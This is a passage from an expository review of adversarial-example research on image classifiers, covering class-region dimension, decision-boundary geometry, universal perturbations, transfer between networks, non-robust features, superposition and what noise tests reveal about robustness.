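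Both numbers describe how widely and evenly the samples spread, and neither is a dimension in the strict sense. A network's output probabilities vary continuously with the image, so around any image with a probability above 90% there is a small ball of images whose probabilities also exceed 90%. Every such region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network.

### From dimension to distance

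Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class region with more dimensions fills more of the input space and so lies closer to any given image. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is a filled ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre and the image are random points in the cube of permitted values. The average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is then approximately

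(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along each axis.

The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the remaining d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance that exceeds R counts.

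For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. The figure of 50 matches a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30. The formula gives only about 11 for those values because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball of radius R.

These distances are too long to explain adversarial examples directly. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, but a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The model shows why extra dimensions bring a region closer, but it doesn't predict how long a successful attack must be.

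### The comparison of 18 networks

If the argument is correct, more robust networks should have class regions that have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by accuracy under strong attacks. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 for natural images. The squared distance from noise to the class region rose from nearly zero to about 600. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances, but the networks ranked in nearly the same order. In the most robust networks, some of the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable pictures of horses, dogs and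 deer.

But the relationship is far from proportional. One network classified 43% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for the standard network, yet its participation ratio for frogs was still 3,016. For dogs it was 1,397. So a network can become much more robust while some of its class regions remain almost as widely spread as before.

The sampling method also causes part of the correlation between dimension and distance. Samples from a class region close to the starting noise keep the noise's high dimension because the search changes them only slightly. Reaching a more distant region requires larger changes, which can leave less of the noise's variation.

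The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically assign the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70%, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from the robust networks' regions. Repeating the comparison with a threshold adjusted to each network would show how much this matters.

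The ranking still supports a connection between robustness and the spread of class regions, especially since Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet. It doesn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training could produce both by pushing the boundaries away from the data.

### Why 25 and 3,060 do not conflict

Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular directions in which a digit image reaches the decision boundary within a perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues measured the spread of a region that may begin well beyond that budget, so either measurement can change without the other.

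Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at a distance of 1.0 from a flat decision boundary, and every point beyond the boundary belongs to another class. A perturbation budget of 0.5 is too small to reach the boundary, while a budget of 5 allows up to 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations that reach it. The region beyond the boundary has 3,072 dimensions in both cases.

A high-dimensional error region doesn't guarantee many adversarial directions around a given image. A tiny ball of misclassified images, for example, would extend equally in all 3,072 dimensions, but an attacker could reach it only by moving in almost exactly one direction.

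### Where the directions lie relative to the data

The realistic variations near any photograph form a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An adversarial perturbation could follow this surface towards images of another class or leave the surface.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the adversarial direction leaves the image surface almost at right angles. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the image surface. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. This is easier than separating the classes within the surface, but it leaves every image close to the boundary. The model resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, except that the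 boundary is bent instead of flat.

Shamir and colleagues first tested the model on artificial images that lay on a surface they knew exactly, with 128 dimensions in an input space of 3,072. They divided the length of each adversarial step by the length of its part along the surface. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(3,072/128), or 4.9. With two kinds of curved surface, the average ratios were 33 and 18, so the steps were much closer to perpendicular to the surface than random directions are. With a flat surface, the ratio was 1.0, so the steps stayed within it.

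For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured the same ratio and also ran attacks that could move only along the surface. For comparison, the table includes √(n/k), where n is the number of input dimensions and k is the number of surface dimensions. If the surface has no special relation to the boundary, √(n/k) is the expected value in both measured columns, because it is the ratio for a random direction and also the extra length that the random-subspace law predicts.

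| Images | √(n/k) | Perturbation length / length along the surface | Length of surface-only attack / unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Shamir and colleagues regard these results as strong support for their model. The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so are most random directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the networks' perturbations pointed away from the surface more than chance would predict, and on MNIST they pointed along it considerably more than chance. Shamir and colleagues note that the autoencoder may overestimate k, which would make the measured ratios too low. Even so, the evidence for dimples is much stronger in the artificial images than in the real ones.

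The unrestricted attacks added faint, shapeless noise, but the surface-only attacks made a different kind of change. One turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top, and another gave an aeroplane the shape and colours of a bird. A person might agree with the network's new answer in such cases.

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) used principal components instead of an autoencoder. He studied twelve networks, three for each of four tasks with small colour images. For each of 10,000 images per network, he found a nearby point on the decision boundary and expressed the perturbation as a sum of steps along the principal components. He then calculated each component's share of the total step size.

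The components that together explain 70% of the variation in the images contributed about 1% of the perturbation or less. Those that explain the next 29% had the largest individual contributions. The components that explain the last 1% contributed little individually, but together they made up between 40 and 80% of the perturbation, depending on the network and the task.

These shares should also be compared with those of a random direction, which gives every component the same share on average, so a group's expected share is proportional to its size. If, for example, 15 of 3,072 components explained 70% of the variation, a random direction would give them a combined share of only 0.5%. The low share of the top components is therefore weak evidence that attacks avoid them. Mouton also added up absolute step sizes rather than their squares, which gives more weight to large numbers of tiny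 steps.

The peak in the middle is more informative because a random direction wouldn't produce one. It suggests that harmful directions tend to be those in which natural images vary slightly, rather than a great deal or hardly at all. Mouton suggests the dimples may lie in these directions, but his measurements don't show the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary tilted towards directions of low variation could produce the same pattern.

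## Directions shared by different images and different models

Counting the perpendicular perturbations around one digit doesn't show whether any of them would fool the network on another digit. If images share harmful directions, an attacker can compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every input, instead of running a new search for each image.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single vectors that each fool an ImageNet network on most photographs. Their algorithm builds such a vector, v, from a collection of training images:

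1. Start with v = 0 and set a limit on its size.
2. Add v to the next image in the collection and classify the result.
3. If the label hasn't changed, find the shortest extra perturbation that takes the image across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.
5. Go through the collection repeatedly until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

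The algorithm may need several passes because a correction for one image can spoil the result for an earlier one. It stops at the first vector that works well enough, so a shorter one may exist.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the vectors for each of six networks from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 other photographs. Colour values ranged from 0 to 255, and they limited either a vector's L2 length to 2,000 or its largest change to any colour value (its max norm) to 10. A length of 2,000 is about 4% of the length of an average image, or a root-mean-square change of about five levels per colour value. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest rates when they tested each network's max-norm vector on the other five networks.

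| Network | Labels changed, L2 limit | Labels changed, max-norm limit | On the other networks, max-norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

These rates count every changed label, even when the network had already misclassified the photograph, so they are not error rates. They still show that one vector can change a network's labels for most images. A vector built from only 500 images, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs.

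With 1,000 classes, a single vector can fool a classifier by pushing images of most classes towards a few others. No single vector can fool a linear classifier on both of two classes, because the harmful direction for one class is harmless for the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet mostly gave perturbed images one of a few dominant labels. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

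A network has many universal perturbations. When the researchers shuffled the training images and ran the algorithm again, they got vectors that looked alike but had cosines of at most 0.1 with one another. Training against some of these perturbations doesn't remove the rest. When they continued training VGG-F, they added one of ten universal perturbations to half of the images. A newly computed perturbation then changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round of the same training, the rate was 80.0%.

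### The boundary normals of many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the universal perturbation for CaffeNet with other vectors of length 2,000. The universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while random vectors changed 10%. An adversarial perturbation made for one image and scaled to the same length also changed far fewer labels than the universal one. The most harmful direction for one image is therefore usually a poor choice for others.

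The flat-boundary model helps explain how closely a universal perturbation must align with an image's shortest path to the boundary. The researchers estimate that random noise must be about 20,000 long to fool these networks on most ImageNet photographs. In the model, this length is r√d, so the worst-case distance r is about 52. A vector of length 2,000 reaches a flat boundary at that distance if its cosine with the shortest path is at least 0.026, an angle of at most 88.5°. A universal perturbation can therefore be almost perpendicular to every image's shortest path. But the required cosine is ten times the typical value for a random direction, and the vector has to reach it for most images at once.

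If the shortest paths of different images were all perpendicular to one another, then by Pythagoras' theorem a vector of this length could change the labels of at most about 1,500 images (the square of 2,000/52). That is 15% of the training collection, and the vector would have no special effect on new photographs. The measured rates are far higher, so the boundaries near different images must have related orientations.

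Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected normals to a classifier's decision boundary, which are the directions at right angles to it. The shortest path from an image to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the image's shortest adversarial perturbation points along the normal near that image. The researchers computed these perturbations for many photographs, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds perpendicular axes and ranks them by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for.

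The normals of a two-class linear classifier would all lie along one axis, while unrelated normals would spread almost evenly over many. CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so a few axes account for much of the normals.

The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 axes. Adding this vector to images in a separate set changed the labels of nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector. The result is close to the flat-boundary model's maximum of about 40%, which applies when an image's normal lies entirely in the 100-dimensional space. The maximum is below 50% because half of the random vectors from that space point away from the boundary. The universal perturbation changes more labels because the algorithm chooses its direction and sign.

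Different images therefore share a group of harmful directions, but they don't all have the same one. Each max-norm perturbation in the table also left between 6% and 22% of the labels unchanged.

### Shared directions in which the boundary curves

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for shared directions in the curvature of the boundary. They used two small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). At the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

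To test whether different images share the curved directions, they collected the most curved ones around 100 training images and extracted the main axes with a singular value decomposition. They then measured LeNet's boundary near 1,000 new images. It curved much more along the leading axes than along random directions, so the curvature around 100 images was enough to predict which way the boundary curves around others.

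Fawzi and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the test images, one within the subspace spanned by the first 200 axes and one perpendicular to it. Noise inside the subspace changed LeNet's answers much more often than perpendicular noise of the same length.

They also measured how much of various vectors lies in the subspace, by dividing the length of each vector's projection onto it by the vector's full length:

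| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise is what chance predicts, √(200/3,072). The adversarial perturbations have a much larger component in the shared subspace, but for LeNet it accounts for only about 41% of their squared length.

These values also show why the two kinds of noise differ, even without considering curvature. Noise inside the subspace typically moves a LeNet image towards the nearest flat boundary by 0.64/√200, or 4.5%, of the noise's length, while noise outside it moves the image by 0.77/√2,872, or 1.4%. Noise inside the subspace therefore moves the image about three times as far towards the boundary as noise of the same length outside it.

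Curvature can add to this effect. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) describes a geometric argument from earlier research that links shared curvature to universal perturbations. If the boundary bends around an image, a step at right angles to the shortest path can reach it. In the earlier example with a radius of 50r, that step is about 10r long. The boundary is also within that distance in the opposite direction, so the perturbation works with either sign. If many images share the direction, one perturbation can fool the network on all of them.

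### The directions a network uses to classify

Jetley and colleagues investigated why a network would learn such sensitive directions. They concluded that the network uses these directions to tell the classes apart.

For each class, the researchers took images of other classes and moved each one to the boundary with that class. They averaged the boundary's second derivatives over these points to find the directions of strongest curvature. Then they moved test images along these directions and recorded the class scores.

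For a CIFAR-10 network, moving an image either way along one such direction raised the score for "frog" until the network chose that class. The network classified a picture of a deer as a frog after the researchers added a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Moving along another direction made the network stop classifying frogs as frogs. The curves of class score against distance along a direction had nearly the same shape for different starting images and were mainly shifted up or down. This suggests that the network adds the effect of each direction almost independently of the rest of the picture.

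Jetley and colleagues then projected every image onto a chosen set of directions, discarded the rest of the image and measured the network's accuracy. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the network's answers, while the same number of the flattest directions was far less useful. The directions useful for classification also contained most of the length of the perturbations produced by several attacks.

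They also confined an attack to one set of directions at a time. The attack needed only small perturbations when the set contained directions the network used for classification, and large ones when it didn't. This is a stronger test than measuring an existing perturbation, because the attack could search for any weakness within each set.

If a network classifies images using the same directions that adversarial perturbations exploit, discarding some of those directions should reduce accuracy without making the network secure. Jetley and colleagues tested this with AlexNet by shrinking each photograph from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and the resizing protected mainly against small perturbations. Perturbations that had changed every label without the resizing changed only 33% with it, but when they were made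 ten times as long, still only about 2% of the length of an average image, they changed 98%.

For a linear classifier, this connection between accuracy and vulnerability is unavoidable, because the weight vector is both the only direction the classifier uses and the most effective direction of attack. The experiments show the same connection in several convolutional networks. They don't prove that every accurate network must be equally vulnerable, because Jetley and colleagues removed directions from already trained networks. Adversarial training can make a network rely on other directions, though this usually lowers its accuracy somewhat.

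The results also need to be reconciled with how little images differ in the 2017 subspace. The 200 curved directions contained only about 1% of the squared length of a difference between two images, less than the 6.5% expected by chance. If networks classify images along such directions, they must strongly amplify small differences between images. A boundary tilted towards directions of low variation, as Tanay and Griffin describe, would have the same effect.

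### Transfer between models for digits

A perturbation that works on many images may still depend on the weights of a particular network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tested the perpendicular perturbations they had found around MNIST digits on a second network with a different number of layers or units.

On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 directions (56%) transferred between the fully connected networks, but only 2.24 of 15.18 (15%) between the convolutional ones. These perturbations align weakly with the first network's gradient, because the method divides the gradient evenly among them. When the researchers used the same method to find just one perturbation per digit, 94% of the successful ones transferred between the fully connected networks and 69% between the convolutional ones.

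Random perturbations from the space spanned by all the directions also fooled the second network, 89% of the time in the fully connected case and 63% in the convolutional case. The share of individual directions that transfer is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack from the same space will succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. They moved each digit along a straight line and recorded where each model's answer changed. Along the adversarial direction of a fully connected network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and a similar network's boundary was 0.32 nearer or further. A perturbation about 20% longer than the first network requires would therefore typically change both networks' answers.

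For most pairs of models, including logistic regression, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary. The same was true along random directions and along lines towards digits of other classes, so the similarity isn't limited to adversarial directions. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps along its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues attribute these gaps to the way their software combined its separate classifiers for the ten digits.

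When the second network had been adversarially trained, the average gap between the two networks' boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63. A perturbation of length 5, the limit in these experiments, still went far past both boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the training they tested mainly caused gradient masking and left the boundary in nearly the same place. Such a network can seem robust to perturbations computed from its own gradients and still fail on those made for another network.

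### Nearly perpendicular gradients between ImageNet models

On larger images, the loss gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each pair of networks, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients at the same photograph. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, or angles of about 88° to 89°. Liu and colleagues concluded that an earlier explanation of transfer, that perturbations are closely aligned with the weights different models learn, does not hold for ImageNet.

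Even so, large perturbations transferred well. The table gives the accuracy of networks that Liu and colleagues did not use to make the perturbations. Perturbation size is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation | Size | Accuracy of other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on one network, small | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Attack on one network, large | 22.5–23.8 | 5–39% |
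| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |
| Attack on four networks together | 17.2–17.8 | 0–6% |

The flat-boundary model explains why large perturbations fool other networks more often than small ones do. A perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 1.25 has an L2 length of about 485. If the other network's boundary is 52 away, as estimated from the universal perturbations, this perturbation would need a cosine of 0.11 with the shortest path to the boundary in order to cross it. A perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 23 would need a cosine of only 0.006. The measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 lie between these values, so a small perturbation should usually fail on another network and a large one should usually succeed.

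The calculation assumes that the gradient is the shortest path and uses one distance for all networks, so it is only a rough guide. It applies most directly to attacks that move in a straight line along the gradient. Large attacks of this kind reduced the accuracy of other networks to between 7% and 25%, which is consistent with the calculation.

The gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular, but they are more aligned than random directions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of 0.0026 and is negative half the time. The measured average cosines between the networks' gradients are 4 to 15 times larger and always positive. The gradients share a small component, which is enough for a long enough perturbation to cross the boundaries of both networks. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped around a photograph of a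 fish, the boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided.

A small common part would also help explain why attacking several networks together works so well. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by all networks and a private part, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other private parts. If the cosine between two gradients is 0.02, the shared part has 2% of the squared length. Averaging four gradients keeps the shared part and halves the length of the private part, which raises the cosine between the average and a fifth network's gradient to about 0.04. An attack that takes many steps can also keep searching for changes that fool all four networks.

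Getting another network to make a particular mistake is much harder. Liu and colleagues chose a wrong class for each photograph and made perturbations of about the same large size that caused one network to assign that class. Other networks assigned the chosen class to at most 4% of the photographs. When they attacked four networks together with perturbations of about 30 levels, the fifth network assigned the chosen class to 11% to 46%.

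Attacks that didn't target a particular class sometimes led different networks to the same mistake. When two networks both misclassified a photograph altered with VGG-16's perturbations, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, although there were 999 possible wrong labels. This suggests that the networks also partly share the regions beyond the decision boundary.

Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged the service's labels to be unrelated to the photograph for 57% of the pictures made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with four networks. They judged the labels to be close to their chosen class for 2% and 18%, respectively.

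The networks in these experiments all date from 2016 or earlier, and the perturbations that transferred well were large. The results don't establish how well perturbations transfer between current vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input.

### A harmful direction found without a model

Two models could share a harmful direction because both learned it from the same data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by constructing a perturbation from the data alone. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and moved each 3 and 7 a distance of 4 along it towards the other class. The altered digits were still easy to recognise, although some contained a faint outline of the other digit.

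This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A quadratic classifier, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%. A convolutional network was less affected and still classified 76% of images correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a perturbation fools a classifier at least some of the time if two conditions hold. A neural network converts the image into internal features and then applies a linear classifier to them. The first condition is that the linear classifier's weights point sufficiently towards the difference between the two classes' average features. The second is that shifting the image shifts the features in nearly that direction. All the models met both conditions except the convolutional network, which failed the second. Shared vulnerability therefore follows from the data for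 accurate linear and quadratic classifiers of 3s and 7s.

The experiment uses large perturbations, with a separate sign for each class. It explains how a common direction can arise, but probably not why nearly invisible changes fool ImageNet networks.

### A task on which perturbations do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also altered the 3s and 7s so that a linear and a quadratic classifier would learn different things from the same images. Before the change, perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time.

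They then changed the values of two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two values is therefore negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so a quadratic classifier can use it to identify the digit perfectly. A linear classifier can only add the two values. Their sum doesn't reliably indicate the digit, so the linear classifier has to use the rest of the image.

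Both classifiers remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Changes to the strokes of the digit fooled the linear classifier, and changes that reversed the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither kind of change fooled the other classifier, so an attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both.

This artificial task is a counterexample to the claim that two accurate and vulnerable models for the same task must share adversarial examples. Whether they share them depends on whether they use the same information. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real image dataset behaves like this task.

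### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class, even in new images. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so different networks learn many of the same ones. An attack changes these patterns, and it transfers to other networks because they depend on them too.

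"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way within the budget. Suppose the average is 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by at most 0.3, it stays positive at 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, so the feature tends to indicate the wrong class and is non-robust.

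The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that leads the network to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

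Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. An altered dog still looks like a dog, but its label might be "cat". Yet Ilyas and colleagues report that the new network classifies the original test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must contain information that helps it recognize real cats.

They chose the wrong classes in two ways. With random choices, the visible content of an image barely helps predict its new label. With a fixed rule, such as always using the next class in the list, the visible content predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relies on it will get the ordinary test images wrong. Good test accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore especially strong evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, cites an accuracy of 43.7% from the original experiment,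 compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and built new training images that contained mainly the features this network used. For each original image, they changed an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last internal layer as the original. Ordinary training on these images gave a new network considerable robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the first.

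### Perturbations that belong to one network

To test whether all adversarial perturbations contain predictive features, Nakkiran searched for some that don't. His attack on a CIFAR-10 network raised the probability of a chosen wrong class in that network while keeping the correct class probable in ten other networks of the same design. He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the wrong label. The first two percentages count only images assigned to the chosen class.

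| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but almost never fooled others. They also didn't help a new network classify ordinary images. After training on the perturbed images, the new network's accuracy on ordinary ones was below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to recognise the visible object and name the next class, as the training labels required.

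In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist. They had claimed only that predictive features cause some adversarial examples. They also think the result supports their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that don't transfer are the same ones that contain nothing for a new network to learn.

Nakkiran's experiment is limited evidence that the networks shared a sensitivity because of predictive patterns in the data. Nakkiran removed whatever ten similar networks would respond to, so it is unsurprising that an eleventh neither responded to the perturbations nor learned from them. The same would happen if the shared sensitivity had another cause. The original relabelling experiment is better evidence for predictive patterns, because the new network had to classify unaltered images.

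Nakkiran also describes a task that has no fragile patterns to learn. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per value. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training images, so the weakness in this task came from overfitting.

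A network can have both shared and model-specific harmful directions near the same image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two, using the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. If an attack transfers to a second model, that is evidence of a shared direction. A failed transfer doesn't establish that the second model is robust, since it may have its own blind spots.

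### Superposition as a shared cause

More recent work looks for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the values of others. This interference is usually small on ordinary images, because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel.

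An attacker can make the effects add up. Suppose that a layer has 100 dimensions and represents its features by random directions of length 1. The cosine between two of these directions averages about 0.08 in absolute value. If an attacker changes 50 unrelated features by 0.1 each, choosing each sign to push a target feature in the same direction, the target feature changes by about 0.4. With random signs, it typically changes by only 0.07. Linear classifiers are vulnerable to many small pixel changes for the same reason.

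*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on superposition and robustness in small artificial models and a ResNet18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) controls the amount of superposition in artificial tasks and finds that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable. Models trained on similar data also developed similar patterns of interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

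The evidence is strongest for artificial models, where researchers know the features and can control how much they overlap. In a network trained on photographs, it is much harder to change superposition without changing something else that might affect robustness.

Superposition and predictive features would both explain transfer between models with similar training data, so transfer alone can't distinguish them. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition. If a perturbation towards "cat" only activated features unrelated to cats, a new network would learn to associate those features with the label, which should help it little in recognising unaltered photographs of cats.

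## What a noise test measures and when it predicts adversarial weakness

A noise test estimates a model's error rate under a noise distribution the tester chooses. Another distribution may give a very different rate. When Zhang and colleagues set the noise radius to 0.1, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 62% of its correct answers under uniform noise but only 44% under Gaussian noise.

An error rate for a whole collection of images doesn't show how often each image fails. If a tester adds noise once to each of 10,000 images and gets 1% wrong answers, every image might fail in 1% of draws, or 1% of the images might fail in every draw. To find out, the tester has to draw noise many times around the same image. Ford and colleagues measured error rates image by image for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate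 of at least 0.1%, so the errors didn't come from just a few difficult images.

### A test that finds no errors

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph with 150,528 colour values, using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and the network classifies all of them correctly. Each noise vector is about 39 units long. If the true error rate on such copies were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

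To turn this error rate into a distance, the tester has to assume a shape for the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, the crossing formula gives an error rate of Q(r/σ), which equals 3 in 10,000 when r is 3.43σ. Under that assumption, the tester can infer a worst-case distance of only about 0.34, less than a hundredth of the length of the noise.

A length of 0.34 is very small for a photograph of this size. Changing every colour value by one step on the 8-bit scale produces a perturbation of length 1.5. So even if the boundary is flat, 10,000 correct answers don't rule out a successful attack of this kind.

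Taking more draws increases the supported distance only slowly, because Q falls so steeply. A million error-free draws would support a distance of 0.45, and a billion would support 0.58. Supporting a distance of 1.0 would take about 4 × 10²³ draws. Stronger noise requires fewer draws, and 10,000 error-free draws with σ = 0.5 would support a distance of 1.7. But networks make many errors in such strong noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise with σ up to 0.4, and it classified only 65% of test images correctly at σ = 0.4.

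If the boundary may have any shape, we can't infer from the test how far it is from the photograph. Ten thousand random draws would miss a tiny ball of errors right beside the photograph, and a billion almost certainly would too.

### From noise errors to a boundary distance

A noise test is much more informative when it finds errors, because the tester can then estimate the distance to the boundary fairly precisely. If 100 of the 10,000 noisy copies fail, the error rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2% with 95% confidence. For a flat boundary, this puts the distance between 0.225 and 0.24, which means an adversarial example is close.

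Ford and colleagues build their case on this relationship. They argue that errors in large noise and adversarial errors nearby are the same phenomenon, and that nobody should be surprised by the second after seeing the first. Solving the crossing formula for the distance gives

r = σ · z(μ),

where μ is the error rate and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a boundary at 0.23 in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the noise would typically be only 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54 long, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

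To test whether neural networks follow this formula, Ford and colleagues estimated, for each test image, the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and the distance to the nearest error that a many-step gradient attack could find. If the boundary were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times σ. They compared ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, with errors further away than its noise results implied.

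This is good evidence for typical images, but the prediction can be far off for a particular image. The nearest known error to the panda photograph, the "indri" image, is a tenth as far away as predicted from the noise errors. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues don't report how often noise produced that label. If it rarely did, the "indri" region must be narrow or strongly curved, and a noise test would overestimate the distance to the nearest error about tenfold.

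### A limit for boundaries of any shape

Even if the boundary isn't flat, when a share μ of the noisy copies fails and μ is below one half, at least half of all the copies lie within σ · z(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23.

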